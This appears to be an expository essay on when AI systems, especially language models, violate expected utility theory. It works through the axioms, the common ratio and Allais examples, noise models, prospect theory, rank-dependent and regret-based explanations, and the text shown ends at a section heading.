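# Expected utility violations in AI systems: structural explanations and what they imply for rationality

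## What counts as a violation, and what a structural explanation would be

Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk, describes an agent that assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the largest total. Economists use the theory both to model how people choose and as a standard for how they should, and since the 1950s they have collected cases in which people depart from it. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of the models' answers, taken together, could not come from an expected utility maximiser. They may come from stable values that are distorted in a regular way. They may also come from noise, from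 switching between several sets of values, or from nothing stable at all. Words like "prefer" and "choose", when applied to a language model, describe a pattern in its answers and imply nothing about experience.

### Lotteries, axioms and the theorem

A lottery, also called a gamble or prospect, is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A sure amount is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. If a lottery L yields the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is a utility function, then the expected utility of L is

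EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The expected utility formula is linear in the probabilities, so halving an outcome's probability halves its weight, whatever the starting probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) list this linearity among the assumptions that human choices contradict.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the formula from four conditions on preferences. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M when it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M when it is indifferent. Write λL + (1 − λ)N for the mixture that gives L with probability λ and N otherwise. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

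- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Preferences do not run in a circle.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some probability λ strictly between 0 and 1 makes λL + (1 − λ)N ~ M. A small change in probability does not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when λL + (1 − λ)N ≽ λM + (1 − λ)N, for every N and every λ above 0 and up to 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them alone.

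*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the theorem that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique up to replacing u by au + b with a > 0, so its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, so if an agent violates even one, no utility function represents its preferences in this way.

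The theorem is conditional, so it does not show that any actual agent meets the axioms. If an agent does meet them, its preferences behave, in Levine's phrasing, "as if" it were maximising expected utility, but it need not store utilities anywhere or compute with them. The theorem also leaves the content of u open, since an agent that wants as little money as possible can satisfy the axioms. Nor does the theorem settle whether an agent that breaks an axiom is thereby irrational.

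According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probabilities can also be read in two ways, as the agent's degrees of belief or, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, as objective chances. Researchers who test language models state the chances in the question and assume that the model accepts them. If it doesn't, an apparent violation may reflect the model's disbelief in the stated chances.

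### A pair of choices that no utility function fits

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. A losing gamble paid nothing. They found that 80% took the sure 3,000 in the first choice and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second.

Suppose one agent makes both of these popular choices, and strictly prefers what it picks. If it maximises expected utility, its first choice means that

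u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) + 0.2u(0),

and its second that

0.2u(4,000) + 0.8u(0) > 0.25u(3,000) + 0.75u(0).

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.25 and adding 0.75u(0) to both sides gives 0.25u(3,000) + 0.75u(0) > 0.2u(4,000) + 0.8u(0). That is the reverse of the second inequality, so the two cannot both hold, whatever utilities u assigns to the three amounts. This pattern, in which a preference reverses when all the winning probabilities are divided by the same number (here four), is called the common ratio effect.

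These choices violate the independence axiom. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, point out that each option in the second question is a mixture of a 25% chance of playing the corresponding option from the first and a 75% chance of nothing. Using one published set of estimates for prospect theory, a rival theory that transforms stated probabilities, among other things, they show that raising the 25% chance of 3,000 to 27% is enough to bring the second choice into line with the first. More generally, they prove that if an agent's departures from the mixture rule stay below ε, measured in probability, then some expected utility function lies close to the function that represents its actual preferences. With both functions scaled to run from 0 to 1 and n possible prizes, the gap is less than (n − 1)ε. Expected utility can therefore be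 a good approximation of an agent's preferences even when a violation shows that it doesn't describe them exactly.

A violation is a pattern of choices that does not maximise expected utility for any utility function over the stated outcomes. No single choice in the pattern is a violation by itself. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make this point with a related example, the Allais paradox, where the axioms allow either of two consistent patterns and give no reason to call one more rational than the other. Similarly, when someone takes the sure 3,000 and then the long shot, we cannot identify either answer as the mistake.

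### Why caution about money is not a violation

Preferring the sure 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000 breaks no axiom, even though the gamble is worth 3,200 on average, because utility need not be proportional to money. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the utility function is concave and the agent is averse to risk. With u(x) = √x, for example, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of 50.6, so the agent takes the sure amount. In the second question, the 25% chance of 3,000 has an expected utility of 13.7 and the 20% chance of 4,000 has one of 12.6, so the agent takes the chance of 3,000, and its two choices are consistent.

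This matters because much of the experimental literature measures caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units in a game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, against an expected value of 10. A utility function of roughly x^0.71 reproduces the GPT-4.1 figure. For a single gamble, any certainty equivalent between 0 and 20 fits some utility function, so these numbers alone cannot reveal a violation. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from the shape of its utility. Finding a common ratio effect requires varying the probabilities.

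### How a language model produces a choice

The usual method is a forced choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models a short prompt with two options, labelled A and B, and an instruction to reply with the letter only. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

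P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is a setting called the temperature. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random with these probabilities. If "A" and "B" are the only serious candidates and the logit of "A" is higher by 1, then "A" comes up 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher score always wins. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read the logits directly in models with public parameters. For the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic they had to estimate the same quantities from repeated answers.

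Many models can write out reasoning before they answer. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses one prompt that allows only a single letter as the answer and another that lets the model take its time and finish with a line naming its answer. With the second prompt, the answer follows reasoning that the model sampled, so two runs of the same question may rest on different arguments. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models comply with the four axioms more often when they reason first. A finding based on single-letter answers may therefore not hold for the same model when it reasons.

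A model's answer is a random draw, so researchers repeat the question and record how often the model chooses each option. Mikaelson and colleagues asked fifty times for each sure amount. Some models also lean towards whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) does the same, and also counts each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. But pooling can't distinguish a model that always replies "A" from one that is indifferent, since both end up at 50%.

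Forced choice can hide indifference in another way. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 language models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended. On questions about stated preferences, they gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Those questions were not about lotteries, but the same problem can arise with lotteries. The common ratio example is a contradiction only if the preferences are strict, and a model with no strict preference in either question will still sometimes give the pair of letters that looks like a violation.

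### Separating noise from violation

The standard model of choice frequencies is the random utility model. Each option L has a fixed utility V(L) plus a random error ε(L), drawn anew for each choice, and the agent chooses the option with the higher total. The larger the gap in fixed utility, the more often the agent chooses the better option. Mazeika and colleagues gave the errors a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For lotteries, one can let V be expected utility, as *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) does, and treat ε as response error.

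Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is a random utility model, with the logits as the fixed utilities and the temperature as the scale of the error. This holds for any model on any single prompt, so it is not evidence of coherent preferences, since the logits may change arbitrarily from one prompt to another. An expected utility account has content only if one function u explains the logits, or the frequencies, across many different lotteries.

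Noise alone can imitate a common ratio effect. Suppose a model takes the sure 3,000 in 80% of runs, and its choices reflect an expected utility function plus logistic errors, the kind that softmax implies, of the same size in both questions. In the second question all the winning probabilities are a quarter of what they were, so the gap in expected utility is also a quarter of what it was, and the errors have more influence. The model should then take the 25% chance of 3,000 in only 59% of runs and the long shot in 41%. If we pair a random run of the first question with a random run of the second, 33% of the pairs show the human violation and 12% show the opposite one. This imbalance looks like a systematic bias, but it can arise without any distortion. However, this kind of noise cannot push the long shot above 50%.

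*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes error added to expected utility from a utility function that is itself random. If the utility function varies from run to run, each draw still obeys independence, so it favours the 3,000 option in both questions or in neither. The predicted share of runs choosing the 3,000 option is then 80% in both questions, which leaves 20% for the long shot.

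### One distortion, and three rival accounts

A structural explanation attributes violations to a single utility function, called the underlying utility function, and a single specified distortion, both of which stay the same from question to question. The distortion systematically transforms the probabilities, the outcomes, or how the agent compares them. The best-known kind is a probability weighting function, which replaces each stated probability with another weight. Choices may also include random error, but a structural explanation does not rely on it to explain the violations.

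Behavioural economists have long explained people's choices in this way. Infante and colleagues, who criticise the approach, describe it as a model of an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. In one experiment they cite, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. The greater weight of a loss than of a gain of the same size explains the gap well, but it does not show that either price is the mug's true value to the student. Similarly, a distortion may account for a language model's answers while the underlying utility function remains a convenient way of fitting them.

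The simplest rival is random error around an undistorted expected utility function, with the predictions worked out above.

Another structural explanation is a mixture of orderings, in which each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. An old example from voting theory shows how consistent rankings can produce inconsistent totals. Suppose a model ranks three items A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Then A beats B in two thirds of runs, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that something like this happens in language models. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with fifty items in each set. If a model has one ranking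 plus independent errors of equal spread, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. In nearly all cases, the answers broke this rule far more than such errors allow, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed.

The evidence against a single noisy ranking on those tasks is good, but less uniform than the headline suggests, since a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, on three of the four tasks. None of the tasks involved lotteries, and the finding doesn't automatically extend to them, because the common ratio effect breaks independence but need not break transitivity. If every ranking in the mixture obeys independence, and the rankings appear in the same proportions in both questions, the mixture makes the same prediction as a random utility function, which is that the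 long shot's share of choices stays at 20%. A mixture can explain a majority reversal only if some of its rankings break independence or their proportions change with the question.

The remaining account is that the model has no standing preference to distort and constructs its answer anew for each question. Large shifts under changes that ought not to matter would be evidence for this. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context (the setting in which the model is used) moved models' preferences much further than paraphrase, option order or temperature did. Buchanan and Foster found a milder effect in choices between financial assets. An option's value to the model could change with its position or with the addition of a clearly inferior third asset, but the ranking of the assets stayed fairly stable. The account can hold to different degrees. A utility function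 that depends on a few contexts is still useful, but it explains nothing if it needs a new set of values for every prompt.

For a model that takes the sure 3,000 in 80% of runs, the accounts come apart as follows.

| Account | Share taking the 20% chance of 4,000 | Effect of rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility plus logistic error of constant size | 41% | None |
| Mixture of expected utility orderings in fixed proportions | 20% | None |
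| One utility function and one distortion | Depends on the distortion; can exceed 50% | None |
| Answers constructed by each question | Any | Possibly large |

### What a structural explanation has to pass

A structural explanation has to fit the choices, which is the least demanding requirement. The formula that Tak and colleagues use for risky choices has five adjustable numbers: one for the curve of the utility function, two for probability weighting, one for how sharply the model responds to differences in value, and one for a general tendency to take or avoid gambles. A formula this flexible will fit many data sets closely, including some produced by a quite different process. A theorist who can also pick a new distortion for each experiment can fit anything, so the definition requires the distortion to be specified.

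A structural explanation has to outperform its rivals in a fair comparison. Testing a distorted utility function against an expected utility maximiser that never errs is too easy, because one stray answer is enough to reject the maximiser. The distorted function should be compared with expected utility plus a realistic error term, and with a mixture that has a similar number of free parameters. The comparison should also use held-out answers, as Chawla and colleagues did when they found that several orderings predicted choices better than one.

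The parameters of a structural explanation have to stay the same when the question changes. This rests on what Tversky and Kahneman call description invariance, the principle that equivalent formulations of a problem should give rise to the same preferences. In the experiment with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, the certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens over repeated runs, but it moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together in one conversation or each in its own. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four models they compared, but their figures measure spread and so indicate the opposite.) A parameter fitted to one of those layouts would be wrong for the other by far more than sampling noise. The same change made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but those models mostly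 seem to calculate expected values, which leaves little distortion to explain. Some changes to the question are also not fair tests. Replacing money with human lives, for example, may rightly change the utilities, though a distortion of probabilities should remain.

Finally, a structural explanation has to predict choices beyond those used to build it. Parameters estimated from one set of lotteries should predict the model's answers to lotteries with other amounts and probabilities, including where its preference will flip. Behaviour is harder to predict when the model is carrying out a task and no one has stated the probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues concede that answers to lottery questions may not predict behaviour in such tasks, and they leave to future work whether their risk profiles can predict, for example, a model gaming the measure that scores it.

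## How one utility function can produce violations

An agent with one utility function can still violate expected utility if it regularly transforms the information it is given before it chooses. Suppose it replaces each stated probability p with a weight w(p). If u(0) = 0, it values a lottery that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at w(p)u(x). When w is curved, dividing two probabilities by the same number can change the ratio of their weights, which makes the common ratio effect possible.

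### The common ratio example resolved

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ (gamma) sets the curvature and γ = 1 gives back w(p) = p. Their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. At that value a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71, so the agent overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Their median utility function for gains was u(x) = x^0.88, which is nearly straight. With these two numbers, the options in the common ratio example have the following values.

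| Option | Weight w(p) | Value, in units of u(3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The agent takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000, as most people do. In each choice, the larger prize is 20% less likely than the smaller one. But its weight is 39% lower when the smaller prize is certain, and only 10% lower when both prizes are unlikely. The utility function hardly matters, because any exponent between about 0.38 and 1.73 gives the same two choices. The curve of w explains them.

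The formula also predicts that a 90% chance of 3,000 still narrowly beats a 72% chance of 4,000, but that the preference flips by the time those chances fall to 85% and 68%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the step away from certainty. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) calls this the certainty effect.

The same parameters do not fit every case. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a 90% chance of 3,000 or a 45% chance of 6,000, 86% of people chose the first, but the second scores slightly higher under the formula, at 0.73 to 0.71. The miss is small, since an exponent of 0.84 would correct it and the estimates come from a different group of people. But Tversky and Kahneman doubted that their formula was accurate in detail. They suspected that the weights also vary with the number, size and spacing of the outcomes. If so, no single function w captures the whole distortion.

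### Why the weights depend on rank

Weighting each probability separately can make an agent prefer a lottery with many prizes to a sure sum larger than any of them. For example, if a lottery has ten equally likely prizes of 90, 91 and so on up to 99, and each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, the weights add up to 1.86 and the lottery is valued well above a sure 100. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option when another gives it at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. The 1979 version of prospect theory weighted probabilities separately, but Kahneman and Tversky restricted it to lotteries with at most two non-zero outcomes and assumed that people discard plainly inferior options before evaluating the rest.

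The economist John Quiggin found a better solution in 1982 with rank-dependent utility. List the outcomes from best to worst as x₁, …, xₙ. Then

RDU(L) = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ),

where π₁ = w(p₁) and, for every later outcome, πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁). In words, an outcome's weight is the weight of doing at least that well minus the weight of doing better. The weights always add up to 1. Consider a lottery with a 10% chance of 100, a 30% chance of 50 and a 60% chance of nothing. With γ = 0.61 the three weights are 0.19, 0.18 and 0.63. The prize of 50 is three times as likely as the prize of 100, but it has no more weight, because it sits in the middle of the ranking, where w is flat.

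Rank-dependent utility also accounts for the Allais paradox. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 82% of people took 2,400 for sure over a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The experimenters then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% took the 2,500. Expected utility implies that the removal should make no difference. Under the weighting function above, the last percentage point before certainty has a weight of 0.088, while the step from 33% to 34% has a weight of 0.005. The agent therefore gives up a chance at the extra 100 to eliminate a 1% risk of getting nothing, but not to raise its chance of winning from 33% to 34%.

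Rank-dependent utility cannot produce some violations, whatever u and w are. It gives each lottery a number that does not depend on the alternatives, so preferences cannot form a cycle. A better chance of a better prize always raises that number, so stochastic dominance holds. Independence also holds when a change to a shared part of two lotteries does not alter the ranking of outcomes, a restricted form called comonotonic independence. Suppose that in the Allais example both options carried a 66% chance of 2,500 instead of 2,400. Raising that shared prize to 5,000 could not reverse the preference, because it is the best prize in both options before and after the change, and the increase adds the same amount to each option's number. An agent that reliably reverses its preference there does not have rank-dependent utility of any kind. Tversky and Kahneman concede that people do violate dominance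 when it is hard to see, and that the 1992 version of their theory can no longer explain why.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

Prospect theory in its 1992 form combines rank-dependent weights with a utility function, which Kahneman and Tversky call a value function, for changes from a reference point:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers and the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students, who each compared dozens of lotteries with series of sure amounts. They apply the weighting function separately to gains, counting down from the best, and to losses, counting up from the worst. For losses, γ = 0.69.

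Together the two functions imply a fourfold pattern. The students' median certainty equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of winning $100 and $78 for a 95% chance. For the same chances of losing $100, it was −$8 and −$84. The students therefore sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern individually, which matters because averaging across people could produce a pattern that no one person has.

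Valuing outcomes as changes from a reference point produces a separate violation, because people tend to avoid risk among likely gains and seek it among likely losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine they had received 1,000 and to choose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the sure 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so an expected utility maximiser with utilities for final amounts has to answer both in the same way.

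Rank-dependent utility without a reference point cannot explain this or another of the 1992 results. When a lottery could end in a loss, the students wanted about two dollars of extra gain for every extra dollar of possible loss. When the experimenters raised all the amounts so that every outcome was a gain, the rate dropped to 0.97 in one problem and 1.35 in another.

The reference point is also the weakest part of prospect theory as a structural explanation. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they have no formal theory of how people frame a problem, and the framing determines what counts as a gain. For a language model, the wording of the question would presumably set the reference point. A theorist who chooses the reference point after seeing the answers can account for almost any effect of wording, so the explanation has content only if the theorist chooses it beforehand.

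The Allais pattern can also arise without distorted probabilities. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) keeps the stated probabilities and divides the outcomes at a reference point determined within the model. The model then weights the loss side by a factor that shrinks as the outcomes spread further apart. The usual Allais choices follow exactly when two inequalities between the utilities of gains and losses hold. Charles-Cadogan compares this with Cautious Utility, a model by Cerreia-Vioglio and co-workers in which the agent has a set of utility functions and values each lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent that any of them gives. Cautious Utility also produces the certainty effect without distorting probabilities, but it is not a structural explanation in the sense used here because it has no single underlying utility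 function.

### Weights as an attitude to risk

Kahneman and Tversky held that w(p) measures how much a probability affects a choice, not a mistaken belief about how likely something is. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still give the chance of winning on heads a weight below one half. But they offered prospect theory only as a description of behaviour, and thought that people would want to correct many of the choices it predicts.

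The philosopher Lara Buchak went further in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* and treated the weights as a legitimate part of what an agent wants. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent has utilities, degrees of belief, and a risk function r that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With the outcomes listed from worst to best this time,

REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

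The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much. Regrouping the terms gives Quiggin's formula with r in place of w. The two theories therefore permit the same choices among lotteries with stated probabilities, and differ only over what the function means. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may have such an attitude to risk.

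The shape of r determines which violations appear. Take r(p) = p², which discounts every uncertain improvement, and suppose 5 million has twice the utility of 1 million. The agent then makes the choices in Allais's original example. It chooses 1 million for sure over a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but it chooses a 10% chance of 5 million over an 11% chance of 1 million. The same function never produces a common ratio effect, because squaring turns a ratio of 0.8 between two probabilities into 0.64 however large or small the probabilities are.

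With r(p) = p/(2 − p) and utility equal to money, the agent prefers the sure 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000 (3,000 against 2,667), but prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000 (444 against 429). Since r(p) is below p everywhere between 0 and 1, an agent can show the common ratio effect without overweighting small probabilities. Underweighting is enough if cutting a probability by a given proportion reduces its weight by a larger proportion near certainty than at lower probabilities.

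### Imprecise representation of numbers

Limited processing may also cause a distortion, without any special attitude to risk. In 2021 the economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed a model in which people represent an amount of money by a noisy internal signal on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, and then make the best estimate they can from that signal. Because the signal is noisy, the best estimate leans towards amounts typical of the situation. A large prize therefore seems smaller than it is, and a chooser who wants only to maximise expected money will turn down some favourable gambles.

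Noise of this kind in the amounts produces caution but no common ratio effect, because the comparison still depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Noise in the representation of probabilities does produce one. Suppose an agent represents a probability by the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and leans towards a typical probability p₀. Its usual estimate w then satisfies

ln(w/(1 − w)) = β ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − β) ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

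where β lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the noise is greater. With β = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.5, the agent treats 80% as 70%, 25% as 34% and 20% as 30%, and represents certainty correctly. Even if its utility is simply equal to money, it values the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,787 and takes the sure 3,000. It then values the 25% chance of 3,000 at 1,023 and the 20% chance of 4,000 at 1,213.

This noise produces what looks like a weighting function, but the noise explanation makes further predictions. The distortion should shrink when the agent has more time or a better way to process the numbers, and it should shift with the range of probabilities the agent is used to. Agents with stronger distortions should also give more variable answers, since both come from the same noise. In people, high stakes do not remove the distortion. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata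 in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. The students still set the cash value of a 5% chance at about three times its expected value. Lack of effort is therefore a poor explanation, though imprecision might persist however hard someone tries.

The account needs some adapting for a language model, because the model's scores for a given prompt are essentially fixed. Imprecise representation would have to appear more when the numbers or wording change than when the same prompt is run again.

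Cruder simplifications can break transitivity, which rank-dependent utility never does. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people round numbers and ignore small differences. Suppose an agent takes the larger prize when two probabilities differ by less than five percentage points, and otherwise compares expected values. It prefers a 29% chance of 500 to a 33% chance of 475, and a 33% chance of 475 to a 37% chance of 450. But it prefers the 37% chance of 450 to the 29% chance of 500, because those probabilities differ by eight points and the 450 gamble has the higher expected value. The agent's preferences form a cycle even though its utility function stays the same.

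### Redescribing the outcomes

Under all of these explanations, the choices violate independence. Another response is that the experimenter has described the outcomes in too little detail. Getting nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If those are different outcomes with different utilities, the choices in the common ratio example need not violate any axiom.

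Regret theory makes this idea precise. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply a formula by the economist David Bell to the common ratio example. If the agent receives y and the other option would have paid z, the utility of the outcome is

y + 1 − exp(−k(y − z)),

where k is positive. The added part is positive when the agent did better than it would have done otherwise, and negative when it did worse. With k = 0.003 and independent draws for the two lotteries, the sure 3,000 is worth 2,985 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,580. In the other choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth −820 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth −23,664. Both usual choices follow. The price is that, at this value of k, missing out on 4,000 counts as heavily as losing about 163,000, which is hard to believe of anyone.

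Koch and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when its preferences range over complete outcomes, which include what each available option would have yielded. The violations reappear when we look only at what the agent received. Its preferences over received amounts may then violate transitivity as well as independence, depending on how we derive them from its preferences over complete outcomes.

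There is direct evidence that regret alone does not explain people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The two choices differed only in what both bets paid if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. In regret theory, people compare what the two bets pay under each change in the index, so a payment common to both should make no difference. But 53% of the managers reversed their preference, violating independence. A question that only lists two lotteries usually leaves unspecified whether the same draw decides both, and regret theory makes no definite prediction without that information.

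The more general objection to redescription is that, without limits on what an outcome may include, every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms, so satisfying them is uninformative. If "3,000 when 4,000 was also on offer" can count as a different outcome from "3,000 when 4,000 was not on offer", then "A when B was available" can count as a different outcome from "A when C was available", and even an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is consistent.

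The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known reply in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. He argued that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Disappointment might pass this test, but an option's position in a list would not. The axioms still constrain preferences under this rule, but they are no longer purely formal, because applying them requires a judgement about what can justify a preference.

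That judgement can be difficult. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which an agent playing Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a one-in-six chance of death and one with a one-in-seven chance. If the agent gives half as much credit for a life saved by the safer gun as for one saved by the other, it picks the more dangerous gun, which seems absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable for a judge who chooses between releasing defendants and demanding bail, and who minds causing harm through state intervention more than failing to prevent it. The example supports Broome's view that the judgement depends on the case. For a language model, it is unclear what would make a forgone prize matter in the required way. Unlike a general appeal to richer outcomes, a specific formula such as Bell's can still be tested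 against the model's answers.

### Agents built with a known distortion

Designers can also give an artificial agent a distortion on purpose. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and normally maximises the expected total. Risk-sensitive versions replace the expectation with another measure, commonly conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. This is a case of rank-dependent utility in which u is the reward and w gives no weight to outcomes outside that share.

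Such an agent need not make the same errors as people. Suppose it values a gamble by averaging over the worst 90% of outcomes. It then values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 3,111, so it prefers that gamble to a sure 3,000. But it values a 25% chance of 3,000 at 500 and a 20% chance of 4,000 at 444, so it prefers the chance of 3,000. This pattern is the reverse of the common ratio effect seen in people. If an AI system violates independence, we can therefore infer little about the distortion until we know the direction of the violation.

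Replacing the expectation can also change how agents learn from each other. In *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026) study players who evaluate their prospects by a non-linear rule and respond to the frequencies of their opponent's past moves. When each player has two actions, play still settles into an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. But the paper also constructs a game where play never settles because a player with two actions uses conditional value-at-risk against an opponent with three.

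An agent's model of its environment can also be distorted. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, describe an agent that plans with distorted transition probabilities w(P) and distorted rewards u(R). They adapt a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some distortion of this kind makes the plan the agent considers best catastrophically bad in reality. The theorem does not imply that real systems have such a distortion.

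A more abstract case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a general reinforcement learning agent, which weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment and favours simple ones. No computer could run it exactly. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, so the probabilities of what happens next add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider treating the missing probability as ignorance. They then calculate values with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities do not add up:

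value = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the weight of the event that utility is at least b, and utilities are not negative. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which that weight is w applied to an ordinary probability.

In AIXI's case, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility that any assignment of the missing probability could give. Suppose the agent gives 0.5 to a future with utility 10 and 0.3 to one with utility 0, and makes no prediction for the remaining 0.2. Its expected utility could be anything from 5 to 7, and the integral gives 5, so the agent is pessimistic about what it cannot predict. Unlike the distortions of stated probabilities above, this pessimism disappears when the probabilities are complete.

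Wyeth and Hutter also show that the same values can come from an ordinary expected utility maximiser if "the history ends here" counts as a separate outcome, with the same utility as the history's worst possible continuation. Even the people who wrote this agent's formula can therefore describe it either as a distorted agent or as an undistorted one with a different utility function.

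## Whether choices alone can separate a utility function from a distortion

Researchers have to infer a language model's utility function and distortion from its choices, because nobody wrote down a formula for its preferences. A close fit does not show that they have found the right pair, since a very different pair may fit just as well.

### Two explanations for the same choices

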